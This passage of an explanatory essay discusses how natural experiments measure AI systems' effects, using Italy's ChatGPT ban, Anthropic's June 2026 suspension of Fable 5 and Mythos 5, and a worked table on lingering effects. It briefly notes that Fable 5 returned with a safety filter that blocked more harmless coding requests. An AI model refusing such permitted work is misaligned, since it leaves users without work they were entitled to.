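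None of the studies measured a world without AI. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots, and many people seem to have got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they had probably not changed the results much. Even so, the studies estimate the effect of losing ChatGPT when substitutes are readily available.

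*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value during the ban relative to less exposed ones. But share prices reflect what investors expect for years ahead, so some of the loss may have come from fear of stricter Italian regulation rather than from work the companies could no longer do that month.

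### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 is a poor test of lasting influence, although it looks like a larger version of the Italian ban. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the models on June 9 and suspended them three days later. Few users could have formed a habit or built a workflow around them in that time.

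The suspended models also had unusually close substitutes. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) notes that customers kept access to all the other Claude models. A researcher who found no drop in output could conclude only that people managed with the older models they had been using the week before.

The withdrawal applied everywhere, so no country can serve as a comparison, as France did for Italy. Researchers could instead compare customers who had switched to Fable 5 immediately with those who had not, although early adopters probably differ in other ways. The effect of the models' return is also hard to isolate, because some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after June 26, before everyone else, and Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter that blocked more harmless coding requests. Any change after July 1 would reflect both the model's return and the filter.

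### What a stop leaves unmeasured

Even a perfect natural experiment of this kind measures dependence on the running system. For a system that has been gone for years, that is the part of its effect that no longer exists. The total effect while the system is running has two parts:

**total effect = (outcome while running − outcome just after the stop) + (outcome just after the stop − outcome if never used)**

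Suppose an office handles 100 applications a day with System A and 80 a day once the agency has retired it. The 20 applications it lost depended on the running system. Whether System A still affects the other 80 depends on how many the office would have handled if it had never used System A, which the stop does not show:

| Daily applications if never used | Total effect while running | Lost at the stop | Lingering effect |
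|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +30 | 20 | +10 |
| 80 | +20 | 20 | 0 |
| 90 | +10 | 20 | −10 |

In the top row, System A might have helped staff to design a simpler application form, which is still in use. In the bottom row, staff have lost skills that they would have kept without System A. An observer who saw only the fall from 100 to 80 would find the same dependence in all three rows, and in the bottom row would think System A had been twice as useful as it was.

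The same ambiguity applies to anything that continues unchanged, such as the 400 procedures that stayed in force when the agency retired System A. In the Italian case, a developer who had learned a programming language with ChatGPT's help in February could still use that language in April. The ban could show which languages people did not take up without ChatGPT, but not which ones they had already learned because of it.

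To tell a lingering effect from no effect, researchers need a comparison with people who never used the system, and that comparison has to continue after the system is stopped. The podcast study comes closest, since its synthetic control still estimates how often people would otherwise be saying "meticulous" two years after GPT-3.5 was replaced in ChatGPT. The equivalent for the office would be a mix of similar offices that never used System A. An investigator should identify those offices and start collecting their figures before System A is retired, because some of them may adopt an AI system soon afterwards.
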